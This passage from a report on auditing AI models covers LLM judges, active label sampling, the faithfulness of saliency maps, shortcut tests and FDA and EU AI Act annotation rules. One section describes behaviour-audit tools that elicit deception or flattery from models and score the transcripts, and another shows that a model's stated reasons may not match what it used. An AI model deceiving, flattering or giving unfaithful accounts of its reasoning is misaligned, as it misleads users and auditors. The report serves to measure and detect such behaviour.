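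Arawjo found that high agreement can make false conclusions more likely. In simulations of ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, an uncorrected judge was most likely to produce a "significant" difference between two equally good systems when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge's ratings contain less noise to hide a small bias, so the bias is more likely to pass a significance test. For yes-or-no judgments, higher agreement did lower the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate was still about 37% in the simulated cases with strong bias.

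In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated data, a student tests whether new instructions improve the written feedback from an interview-practice program. The new instructions make the feedback shorter, but the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. Its scores therefore show no improvement (a change of −0.08 points out of 25), even though their agreement with the human scores is 0.83. After a correction based on 15 human labels per version, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points, close to the 1.5 that Arawjo built into the data. The student can make this correction without knowing that length biased the judge's scores.

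A model judge can agree with people on most answers without reducing the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks a random 5% of its answers wrong will agree with people on about 90% of answers and give an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. But its judgments have zero correlation with the human labels, so using them doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

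### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on what any correction method can achieve. It applies to yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is correct or safe, when people label a simple random sample and the estimate has to be unbiased. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the audited model is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The auditor therefore can't cut human labelling by more than half, however many machine judgments are available.

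Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 50 mistakes. The most useful judge within that limit flags all 50 wrong answers and also 50 right ones. Half of the flagged answers are then right, and only a person can tell which. For this judge, ρ² is 0.47. A judge whose 50 mistakes were all missed wrong answers would flag nothing and have no value.

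The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. This maximum is 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes and 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

Actual savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test that compares chatbots' answers, yes-or-no judgments doubled the value of a human label only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. It raised the value of a human label to slightly more than double for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models at least as strong as the judge.

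The models in those experiments are old, but the theorem applies to any model that is better than every available judge. It also applies to human judges, so if crowd workers are less accurate than the model they are checking, their labels can at most double the value of a small set of expert labels.

An auditor can avoid the limit if judging is easier than doing the task. For example, a judge with a physician's rubric only has to check whether an answer recommends a biopsy, which is easier than deciding whether the patient needs one. The same may be true of some evidence audits. Recognising that a saliency map is bright over a ruler takes no skill in diagnosing melanoma, so a general-purpose model could be much better at it than the classifier is at diagnosis. This depends on the fault, though, because a judge would need dermatological knowledge to decide whether the texture of the skin beside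 a lesion is legitimate evidence.

### Judges in safety and behaviour audits

Sometimes the auditor has to show that a failure rate is below a limit rather than estimate it. For this, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a method that uses the human labels to measure the share of real failures the judge flags and the share of good responses it flags by mistake.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good responses. For a model exactly at the limit, it would flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of responses. The auditor therefore checks whether the share of responses flagged is convincingly below 30%, allowing for uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates.

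The table gives the results of their formula for 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, along with results for the other two approaches. Each entry is the highest estimated failure rate at which a model would still pass, when a model exactly at the limit is allowed to pass at most 5% of the time. Higher numbers are better because fewer safe models fail.

| Method | Judge flags 90% of failures, 10% of good responses | Judge flags 70% of failures, 30% of good responses |
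|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 18.8% | 6.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20.3% | 18.3% |

With the better judge, 10,000 extra labels help the auditor very little. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels, so running the judge on a million responses would hardly help. With the worse judge, Feng and colleagues' method does much worse than ignoring the judge. They acknowledge that prediction-powered inference is statistically stronger, and offer their own method mainly because it shows what kind of mistakes a judge makes, which helps in choosing a judge.

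Automated behaviour audits depend even more on judge models. In Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from the AI developer Anthropic, one model holds conversations designed to bring out a behaviour such as deception or flattery, and a judge model scores the transcripts. When Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025, its researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering several behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

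Forty transcripts are enough to separate a good judge from a bad one, but the true correlation could be roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Rank correlation also can't show whether a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, since adding two points to every score leaves the order unchanged. And a judge might be reliable on flattery but unreliable on deception, which would be hard to detect in a pooled set of 40.

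An auditor who wants to publish rates for particular models needs more labels. Arawjo recommends 30 per condition, so three behaviours in two models would take 180 hand-labelled transcripts. Even that is too few for rare behaviour. If a model deceives the user in 1% of conversations, 30 random transcripts have only a 26% chance of including at least one case. The auditor would need to enrich the sample with transcripts that the judge flagged.

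### Choosing which examples to label

Prediction-powered inference can use an ordinary random sample. Active testing also saves labels, but it uses a model to choose which examples people label and then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection.

The simplest version divides the examples into groups and uses Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. A group whose examples nearly all give the same result needs few labels, because a handful shows what the rest look like.

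Suppose software has marked 2,000 of 10,000 photographs as having unusual colours. The classifier relies on an artifact in 40% of those and in 2% of the other 8,000, which is 9.6% overall. The standard deviations within the two groups are 0.49 and 0.14. All three plans below estimate the overall rate to within about 3 percentage points.

| Plan | Ordinary photographs | Unusual photographs | Total outlines |
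|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 320 | About 80 | 400 |
| Grouped, in proportion to size | 235 | 59 | 294 |
| Grouped, Neyman allocation | 108 | 95 | 203 |

The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations before labelling anything. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate them with a smaller, cheaper model. They ask it each question ten times, group the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varies, and give more of the human labels to the groups with more varied answers.

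On four tests with checkable answers, this method matched the precision of random sampling with 22.9% fewer labels on average. The savings ranged from 15% (68 labels instead of 80) to 28% (144 instead of 200). Dividing the labels among the groups differently would not have saved much more. In one experiment, the method reduced the squared error by about 16% on average, compared with 17% for the ideal allocation. Larger savings would require groups that separate the model's failures from its successes more cleanly.

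Uneven allocation also works with prediction-powered inference, because people can review more of the kinds of examples on which the judge is unreliable. Kim gives a case with two groups of 500, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best split takes 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total, while equal sampling rates would need about 101 for the same precision. The largest saving over equal rates in the cases Kim examined was 12.9%. A badly chosen split can require many more ratings. Reviewing 150 examples from the first group and 45 from the second, 195 in total, gives no more precision than the best split's 94.

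Other methods set each example's chance of selection individually. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to predict where the audited model will do badly, and samples those examples more often. Across four text-classification tasks, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling for the same number of labels. The second model could be much smaller than the audited one.

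Other results are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues adapted this approach to models that write out their answers, and it did no better than random sampling. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found that it did worse than random sampling on two sets of everyday photographs. They think the second model was bad at predicting where the classifier would fail. An example that the second model wrongly rates as easy is rarely sampled but gets a very large weight when it is, so a few such examples can change the estimate a lot.

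The proposed remedy combines the two ideas. A strong model first predicts the label of every example, which accounts for part of the classifier's error. The auditor then selects examples to label by how much error is likely to remain. On the photographs, this beat both random sampling and ordinary active testing with most settings, but one setting did about as well as random sampling on one of the two sets.

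Selective sampling also makes label quality more important. In one of Berrada and colleagues' experiments, on sentences from film reviews, active testing performed poorly, which they traced to wrong labels. Of the 45 sentences on which the audited model's prediction differed most from the label, 75% were mislabelled. Sampling that targets likely failures tends to pick such sentences, and each one can greatly affect the result. Active testing worked well once they removed the sentences with suspicious labels.

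An auditor who pays for new annotations can't filter them so easily, because a surprising outline may indicate a shortcut. For the skin-lesion audit, it would be better to spend some of the savings on a second dermatologist for the photographs with the most weight.

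## Can the score mislead even when the annotations are good?

Even if dermatologists have outlined every lesion in the archive correctly, a classifier that relies on a ruler in the image can still get a high alignment score. The score compares the outlines with a saliency map, which is only an estimate of what the classifier used.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it shows what the model used. An alignment score measures plausibility, since it rises whenever the map matches the human marks. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) repeats a warning from Jacovi and Goldberg that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people then trust a prediction without good reason.

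Some medical studies check only whether a model's explanations look plausible. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correctly classified images and rated them 4.39 out of 5 on average. They would have given the same rating to equally plausible maps that had nothing to do with the classifier.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency method depends on the model. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the maps again. The other shuffles the training labels, trains a new network to memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

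Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM maps. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps even when every layer was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds sharp changes in brightness without using any network.

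A dark mole on pale skin has a strong edge, so a method like this would put most of the saliency on the mole for any classifier, even one that relied on something else. A ruler has strong edges too, so the same method could make a classifier that ignores rulers look as if it used them.

Auditors can't reliably catch this by eye. Adebayo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, and could still make out a bird in its output after randomising several blocks of the network. The randomisation had mainly changed which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. An auditor who drops the plus and minus signs before applying a cutoff would lose that difference.

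Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these failures may come from the test images rather than the saliency methods. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object. An auditor should therefore run the tests on the audit's own photographs.

Recent results on randomisation tests still vary widely between methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a method that sends the output score backwards through the layers. Randomising the last three layers left its maps almost unchanged, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) passes this kind of test easily. On 100 photographs, the regions it selected for a trained network and a fully randomised one had an average IoU of 0.042.

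The verdict can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between one type of map before and after full randomisation, which looks like a clear failure. But the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps. For example, if three regions score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, reversing their scores still gives a cosine similarity of 0.98. An alignment score usually depends on the top-scoring pixels, so their overlap is the better measure for an audit.

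*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a map can pass the test of changing when the network's weights change and still explain nothing. For example, a map of random noise generated from the weights would change completely whenever they did.

### Bright regions and missing ones

Even a map that depends on the model may highlight things the model doesn't need. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that prominent features drive these maps, whether or not they are informative for the task. It disputes the usual reading of the horse photographs with the source tag. The tag was bright on the map and did occur with horses, but this doesn't establish that such maps reveal what a model has learned. The better evidence was the edited picture of a Ferrari, where adding the tag changed the classifier's answer.

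A map can also miss a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in some training images, and the model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep and couldn't have highlighted the patch, which wasn't in the picture. Scoring the map against an accurate outline of the sheep would therefore have given a reassuring result for this example.

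The skin-lesion archive could cause the same problem. None of its malignant images contains a coloured patch, so a classifier could learn to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer, and no map of a malignant image would show this.

### Different methods, different rankings

The choice of saliency method can reverse a comparison between models. *Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, 2023) used two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, to compute Boggust and colleagues' scores for four classifiers on 100 ImageNet photographs. XRAI scores whole regions instead of single pixels. Two of the classifiers were convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small neighbouring areas, and two were transformers, which can relate distant areas directly. The human data came from an earlier user study.

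| Classifier | Type | Mean IoU with XRAI | Mean IoU with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.079 | 0.264 |

Swin ranks last with XRAI and first with Grad-CAM, and its score differs significantly from EfficientNet's in both cases. The networks, photographs and human marks were the same, so at most one ranking can be right about which networks rely more on the evidence people use.

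Morrison and colleagues call the work preliminary. They tested only two saliency methods and took the Grad-CAM maps from the last layer of each network, and another layer might have given different results. But annotating more photographs wouldn't remove a reversal caused by the saliency methods.

The best method may also depend on the kind of picture. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023), people and a model tried to classify photographs from selected segments alone. Grad-CAM's segments were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, and the reverse was true for XRAI's.

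### Chest X-rays against radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven saliency methods on networks trained to recognise ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. It compared the saliency maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. A separate group of three drew a second set of outlines, to measure how well other experts matched the first. The researchers released expert outlines as CheXlocalize.

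They scored each finding only on X-rays where it was present and the network had detected it. Grad-CAM generally performed best of the seven methods, but its mean IoU with the reference was on average 26.6% lower than the second group's (95% interval 18.1% to 35.0%). Its score in the pointing game was 29.4% lower.

The results behind these averages varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The gap tended to be largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

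The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the hardest for an auditor to interpret. The network detected these devices very well, with a 96.9% chance of ranking a random X-ray with a device above one without. Yet the mean IoU was 0.163, and the map's most important point fell inside the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have used a shortcut, such as other signs that a patient is seriously ill. Or it may have used the tubes themselves, but Grad-CAM's maps were too coarse to trace anything so thin. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method is responsible for poor results like these.

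Their results may also be better than an ordinary audit would get, because they combined 30 networks for each test and the best single network had a lower IoU on every finding.

The later paper *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much higher score, a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images. It used a different type of scan and network, so it doesn't contradict the X-ray results, but it shows that a low score isn't inevitable.

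*MedicalPatchNet* also uses the CheXlocalize outlines to compare Grad-CAM and two related methods with a network that classifies an X-ray patch by patch. Such a network produces its map as part of the calculation, so there is less doubt that the map is faithful.

### What people mark and what they use

Even a carefully drawn annotation can also leave out evidence that a model is right to use. In Boggust and colleagues' hockey example, the score would count a model's sensible use of the ice rink as a mismatch, even if the puck were outlined perfectly.

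For text, Carton and colleagues tested whether human rationales contain what a model needs. They ran each model on the full text, on the marked words alone, and on the text without the marked words. With p as the probability that the model gives its original answer:

- Sufficiency = 1 − (p on the full text − p on the marked words alone)
- Comprehensiveness = p on the full text − p without the marked words

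A negative difference counts as zero. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a film review is positive, 60% sure from the marked words alone, and 70% sure with those words removed. Sufficiency is then 1 − (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.65, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

A sufficiency of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing what an empty rationale would score. If the model is 50% sure when it receives no text, an empty rationale already scores 0.55. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale sufficiency so that an empty rationale gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The 0.65 then becomes (0.65 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55), or 0.22.

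One study tested four types of model on six datasets. On five of them, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for much simpler ones. The rationales' comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5, so the model often kept much of its confidence without the marked words. If better models make more use of words that people leave unmarked, an alignment score could fall as a model improves.

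Some of the failures were due to the annotators and others to the model. One annotator, marking evidence to support a claim about when the album *No Way Out* came out, left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another example, a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying down" in the next. The annotator marked exactly those words, which show that the sentences conflict, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model hadn't learned that the two words were incompatible.

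These tests measure how words affect a model, so they can't establish what the annotator relied on. Showing the marked evidence to another person is a more direct check. If a second dermatologist can't reach the same diagnosis from the marked pixels alone, the first probably used something outside them. A model might not do equally well with the same pixels, though. In the experiment with photograph segments, people and the model performed differently on the segments that people had chosen.

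### When the model may be right to disagree

The dermatologist who explored the melanoma classifier wondered whether it was detecting "really subtle changes that we are not picking up" in the skin around a lesion. Cancer can extend into that skin, but nobody tested the idea in that session. An alignment score treats reliance on this skin the same as reliance on a ruler.

Photographs from other clinics could help distinguish the two explanations. If the surrounding skin contains real signs of cancer, using it should still help a classifier in a clinic with different cameras and habits, whereas an advantage that came from one clinic's rulers or lighting should disappear. The auditor can measure the benefit by covering the surrounding skin and checking how much accuracy falls. This test requires reliable diagnoses, preferably from biopsies, but no outlines of suspicious features.

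A pass mark for alignment would create a bad incentive, because a developer could meet it by training the classifier to ignore everything outside the lesion, including signs that dermatologists haven't yet learned to recognise.

### Language models that give their own reasons

A language model can list the words behind its answer without a separate saliency method. Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight models to do this and used Cohen's kappa to compare the lists with human rationales. They used news articles from a dataset about signs of forced labour.

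| Text | Agreement between models and people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| English film reviews | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News, excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| News, physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| News, abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Evidence about climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was higher where obvious keywords revealed the answer, such as "hours" in an article about overtime. Agreement on climate claims was low partly because the people often disagreed with one another (their kappa was only 0.36). Gemma 3 agreed with people most overall, although it was one of the less accurate models on the news articles.

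High agreement between a model's stated reasons and the annotations wouldn't show what the model used to reach its answer. Suppose a film review ends with "4 out of 5 stars". A model could answer from the rating alone and then list "wonderful" and "moving" as its reasons, because it has learned from human writing that people give such words as reasons. If annotators had marked the same two words, kappa would be 1 even though the model had used neither.

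Brandl and Eberle therefore tested faithfulness separately, by masking the listed words and measuring how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. In the invented example, masking "wonderful" would make little difference. In their experiments, the models' own lists were at least as faithful as the human rationales, and better than saliency methods at identifying the first few words that mattered.

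But that comparison favoured the lists. The lists have no order, so the researchers chose which words to mask first by testing which ones lowered the model's preference most, while the saliency methods had to use their own rankings. When the researchers masked the words the models had listed in random order, the effect was weaker.

Masking also creates text that nobody would write. In the long news articles, a model's preference for the right answer sometimes fell and then recovered as more words were masked, possibly because removing one phrase changed the meaning of the rest. Masking is still much better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with people, because it shows how changing the input affects the model's output.

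### A low score as a lead

Boggust and colleagues accept that their scores inherit the faults of the saliency method. The scores work with any such method, so auditors can switch as better methods appear. They also treat low alignment as a reason to investigate further. When a classifier recognised a snowmobile from a helmet, they suggested examining more pictures of snowmobiles and helmets to find out whether it relied on helmets.

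This is a good defence of using low scores to find problems. A false lead takes only a few minutes to check, and the melanoma classifier's reliance on artifacts was discovered this way. But the defence doesn't apply to high scores. An auditor who sorts 600 images by score and opens the lowest 50 won't see the images that scored high because an unfaithful map happened to overlap the lesion.

It also doesn't justify rejecting a model on the maps alone, which is roughly what the dermatologist did. The decision may well have been right, because the artifacts occurred only in benign images. Pasting the artifacts onto malignant images would have directly tested whether the model relied on them.

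### Planting a known shortcut

An auditor can find out whether a score detects shortcuts by creating one. For the skin-lesion audit, the test could work like this:

1. Paste a blue dot beside the lesion in half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones, and train a copy of the classifier on them.
2. Paste the dot onto malignant test images. If the copy now calls many of them benign, it has learned the shortcut.
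3. Compute saliency maps for test images with the dot, and check whether the dot is among the selected pixels.
4. Train another copy on images where the dot is equally common in both classes. Confirm that pasting the dot doesn't change its answers, then check that its maps leave the dot out.

The last step is easy to skip, but without it a saliency method that highlights every bright object would pass.

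The auditor knows where the dot is, so nobody has to outline it. The auditor can test the alignment score itself on photographs that already have outlines, such as those in the 2016 ISIC dataset. Saliency coverage, the share of the model's evidence inside the outline, should be clearly lower for the copy that learned the shortcut. If the difference in coverage between the two copies has a standard deviation of 0.25 across images, about 24 images are enough to measure the average difference to within 0.10. If the score can't distinguish two classifiers that differ this much, there is little point in spending $10,000 on 600 new outlines for it.

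A score that passes the test with a blue dot may still miss other shortcuts. A faint colour tint over the whole image would be a harder test, and malignant images without the dot would show whether the score misses a shortcut based on the dot's absence. The test also uses copies rather than the classifier under audit.

Once the maps suggest a possible shortcut, the auditor can test directly whether that classifier relies on it. Achara and colleagues mask the regions that their maps flag as shortcuts and check whether performance changes. Masking an equally large area elsewhere in the image is a useful control, since any unfamiliar grey block may confuse a classifier.

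Rychener and colleagues built a text task in which the key evidence is known without human annotation. A model reads a passage and decides whether it contains the answer to a question. If the passage does, the sentence with the answer has to be the key evidence, because the question can't be answered without it. Removing that sentence lowered the models' confidence much more than removing all the others. An auditor can use the task to reject saliency methods that fail to find the sentence, before paying anyone to highlight text.

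Some tests don't need a saliency method. *UNMASK* (2026) checks text classifiers on examples where a suspected cue points to the wrong answer. Suppose a director's name appears mostly in positive film reviews, and the classifier mislabels 30% of 200 negative reviews that mention the director but only 10% of 200 that don't. The difference is five standard errors, which is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the name or on something that appears with it. This test needs only answer labels, but testing for the archive's coloured patches would still require edited images.

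All of these tests require someone to name or recognise the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can predict a patient's sex or race from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that make this possible. A classifier could use such features as a shortcut inside the region that experts outline, which would raise its alignment score. An auditor who suspects this could compare error rates between men and women, which requires each patient's recorded sex and diagnosis but no outlines.

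## What annotations do regulators require for high-stakes uses?

The medical-device rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union's AI Act both leave the main choices about annotation to the developer, who has to justify and document them. Neither specifies how many examples a developer must annotate or how many people must annotate each one, and neither requires evidence annotations for checking why a model gave an answer.

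| Decision | FDA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | The company justifies its number | Data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| Annotators per example | The company reports its number | No rule |
| Disagreements between annotators | The company describes its method | No rule |
| Wrong labels | The company plans how to deal with them (draft advice) | Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
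| Location of a finding | Needed if the device marks or outlines findings | No rule |
| Evidence behind the model's answer | No request | No request |

### Detection software in the United States

The FDA's most detailed advice on annotations, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), is about computer-assisted detection, meaning software that marks suspicious places on scans and X-rays for a clinician to examine. The advice is final but not binding, so a company can use another method that satisfies the law. It doesn't cover skin photographs or software that makes a diagnosis, but the FDA's later advice on AI cites it as an example of how to set a reference standard, meaning the best available determination of the truth.

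A reference standard can come from a biopsy or laboratory test, a follow-up examination, another device, or clinicians who interpret the images, whom the FDA calls "truthers". A company that uses truthers should report how many there were, their qualifications and experience, and what instructions and patient information they received. If there were several, it should also explain how it combined their answers. The FDA doesn't rule out using a single truther, and it doesn't prefer a majority vote to adjudication.

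The truthers should not also be readers, the clinicians whose performance the study measures with and without the software. Otherwise the study would compare some readers with their own earlier opinions. Keeping the groups separate requires more experts, but the truthers may do only a small part of the work. For 200 cases, three truthers who each examine every case once provide 600 readings, while ten readers who each examine every case with and without the software provide 4,000.

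The company must justify the number of cases statistically and clinically. A binding regulation for these devices also requires enough cases from important groups, such as patients with another disease or images from a particular type of scanner, to estimate performance in each group with a confidence interval, but it doesn't limit the interval's width. If the software finds 18 of 20 cancers in one group, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. The FDA says a group needs enough cases for statistical significance only if the company makes a specific claim about that group.

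Companies may add diseased or difficult cases to make a study more efficient, but the FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. An auditor who oversamples photographs with suspicious saliency maps to find faults should therefore do so separately from the performance study.

A company seeking FDA clearance also can't count on reusing its annotated test cases indefinitely, because developers can gradually adjust a model to a test set they use repeatedly. The FDA therefore encourages companies to collect new cases after retraining the software. A company that wants to reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing database, keep them away from the developers and set a small fixed limit on how often it uses each one. If the limit were three uses and each test needed 600 cases, the company would have to annotate about 200 new cases per update.

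### When the location matters

Suppose an X-ray shows one lung nodule, and the software marks a rib instead. With only a yes-or-no label for the X-ray, this counts as a success, because the patient does have a nodule. If a clinician has marked the nodule's location, the same result counts as a miss and a false alarm.

In its companion guidance, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data*, the FDA therefore says that the reference standard often has to cover the location and extent of a finding as well as its presence. The company then needs a rule for deciding when a mark is close enough, and should fix it before the evaluation. With C as the area the software marked and R as the area in the reference standard, the FDA's list of common rules includes:

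- |C ∩ R| / |C|, the share of the software's mark that lies inside the reference area
- |C ∩ R| / |C ∪ R|, which is IoU
- whether the centre of the software's mark falls inside the reference area

The first score has the same formula as saliency coverage, and the last resembles the pointing game. But C is the software's answer, so these scores measure whether the software marked the right place, regardless of the evidence it used. The FDA sets no minimum for any of them.

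A company that has paid for these locations could reuse them in an evidence audit by replacing C with the set of salient pixels. A skin-lesion classifier that outputs only "malignant" or "benign" needs a diagnosis for each photograph, so its developer may have no outlines to reuse.

### The FDA's draft advice on AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) offers similar advice for AI-enabled medical devices in general, which would include a skin-lesion classifier. It was still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year, but Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had become a top priority for the following 12 months.

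In the draft, the FDA says that the reference standard should reflect the clinical task, such as classifying a disease, drawing an outline or placing a box. If clinicians supply the reference standard, the company should report how many took part, their qualifications, the data and grading protocol they received, and how it settled their disagreements. It should also measure how much clinicians differ from one another or from their own earlier answers, and say whether that variation is normal for the task. Measuring these differences requires annotating at least some cases twice.

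The FDA also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions. Dermatologists who correct the same machine-drawn outline aren't fully independent, even if they never see each other's work. A company that used such outlines would presumably have to disclose them as part of what the annotators received.

The draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites "may be appropriate" for testing a device, and that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. Three sites can still miss a common problem. If 30% of clinics have a practice that causes the classifier to make errors, such as measuring only suspicious lesions, the chance that none of three randomly chosen clinics has it is 0.7³, or 34%.

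The FDA warns that a model might wrongly learn to use a feature such as a ruler in photographs of melanoma, and that this is especially hard to spot when the test data contain the same feature. It advises companies to use representative data, keep test data separate and report results for subgroups, but it doesn't ask them to compare a saliency map with an expert's outline.

The advice is less settled for software that writes free text, such as treatment plans. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before they reach the market.

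### One device's test set

*From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation of radiology devices, lists test results for several devices that the FDA has cleared. One of them, BriefCase (clearance number K214043), flags chest X-rays that may show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and was tested on 619 X-rays. The numbers of flagged X-rays below are calculated from the published percentages.

| X-rays | Number | Flagged | Result | 95% interval |
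|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumothorax | 139 | 131 | Sensitivity 94.2% | 89.9–97.8% |
| Without pneumothorax | 480 | 44 | Specificity 90.8% | 88.1–93.1% |

The interval for sensitivity is wider because it depends on only 139 X-rays. Another cleared device, Aorta-CAD, had a test set of 5,000 images, according to the consultancy Innolitics' guide to testing medical software, *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*. That is about eight times the size of the first device's test set, so the FDA does not seem to expect a standard size in practice either.

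Three quarters of the X-rays that BriefCase flagged showed a pneumothorax (131 of 175), but this figure would be much lower in a hospital where the condition is rarer. If 200 of 10,000 X-rays showed one, the software would flag about 188 of them and about 900 of the others, so only 17% of its flags would be right. The FDA's 2022 guidance gives the same warning about detection studies that include extra diseased cases.

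To calculate sensitivity and specificity, someone has to decide whether each X-ray shows a pneumothorax, but nobody has to mark where it is. The results therefore can't show whether the software detected the collapsed lung or the chest drain that doctors often use to treat it. Suppose 60 of the 139 patients already had a drain and the software flagged all of them. It would then have flagged 71 of the other 79, a sensitivity of 90%. If 100 patients had drains and were all flagged, it would have flagged only 31 of the other 39, or 79%. An alert matters most for the patients without drains, since nobody has treated them yet. A yes-or-no label for drains on each X-ray would be enough to check this.

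### What the AI Act says about data

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring or credit decisions and many medical devices. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train and test these systems. It requires developers to manage steps such as annotation and labelling properly, and to look for gaps and possible biases in the data.

Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and they must take account of the place and setting in which it will be used. An archive of photographs from one country's specialist clinics might therefore be a poor basis for software that family doctors will use elsewhere.

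The Act sets no maximum rate of label errors. Whether a 5% error rate is acceptable depends on the system's purpose and on what the developer could reasonably have done about the errors. The developer also has to document its labelling procedures and test the system against metrics and thresholds that it chose in advance. Technical standards may eventually make these duties more specific, but the EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were delayed.

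The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the new dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| High-risk system | When the data duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
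| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The original date was 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A company that launches a skin-lesion classifier in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 10, unless the classifier is intended for public authorities. The EU's separate medical-device rules would still apply.

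The European Commission could also reduce the AI Act's duties for medical devices before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

### Hiring and credit

A developer of high-risk hiring or credit software will have to check its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. This is harder than checking a skin-lesion classifier, because the developer may not know which applicants belong to which group or whether the software's decisions were right.

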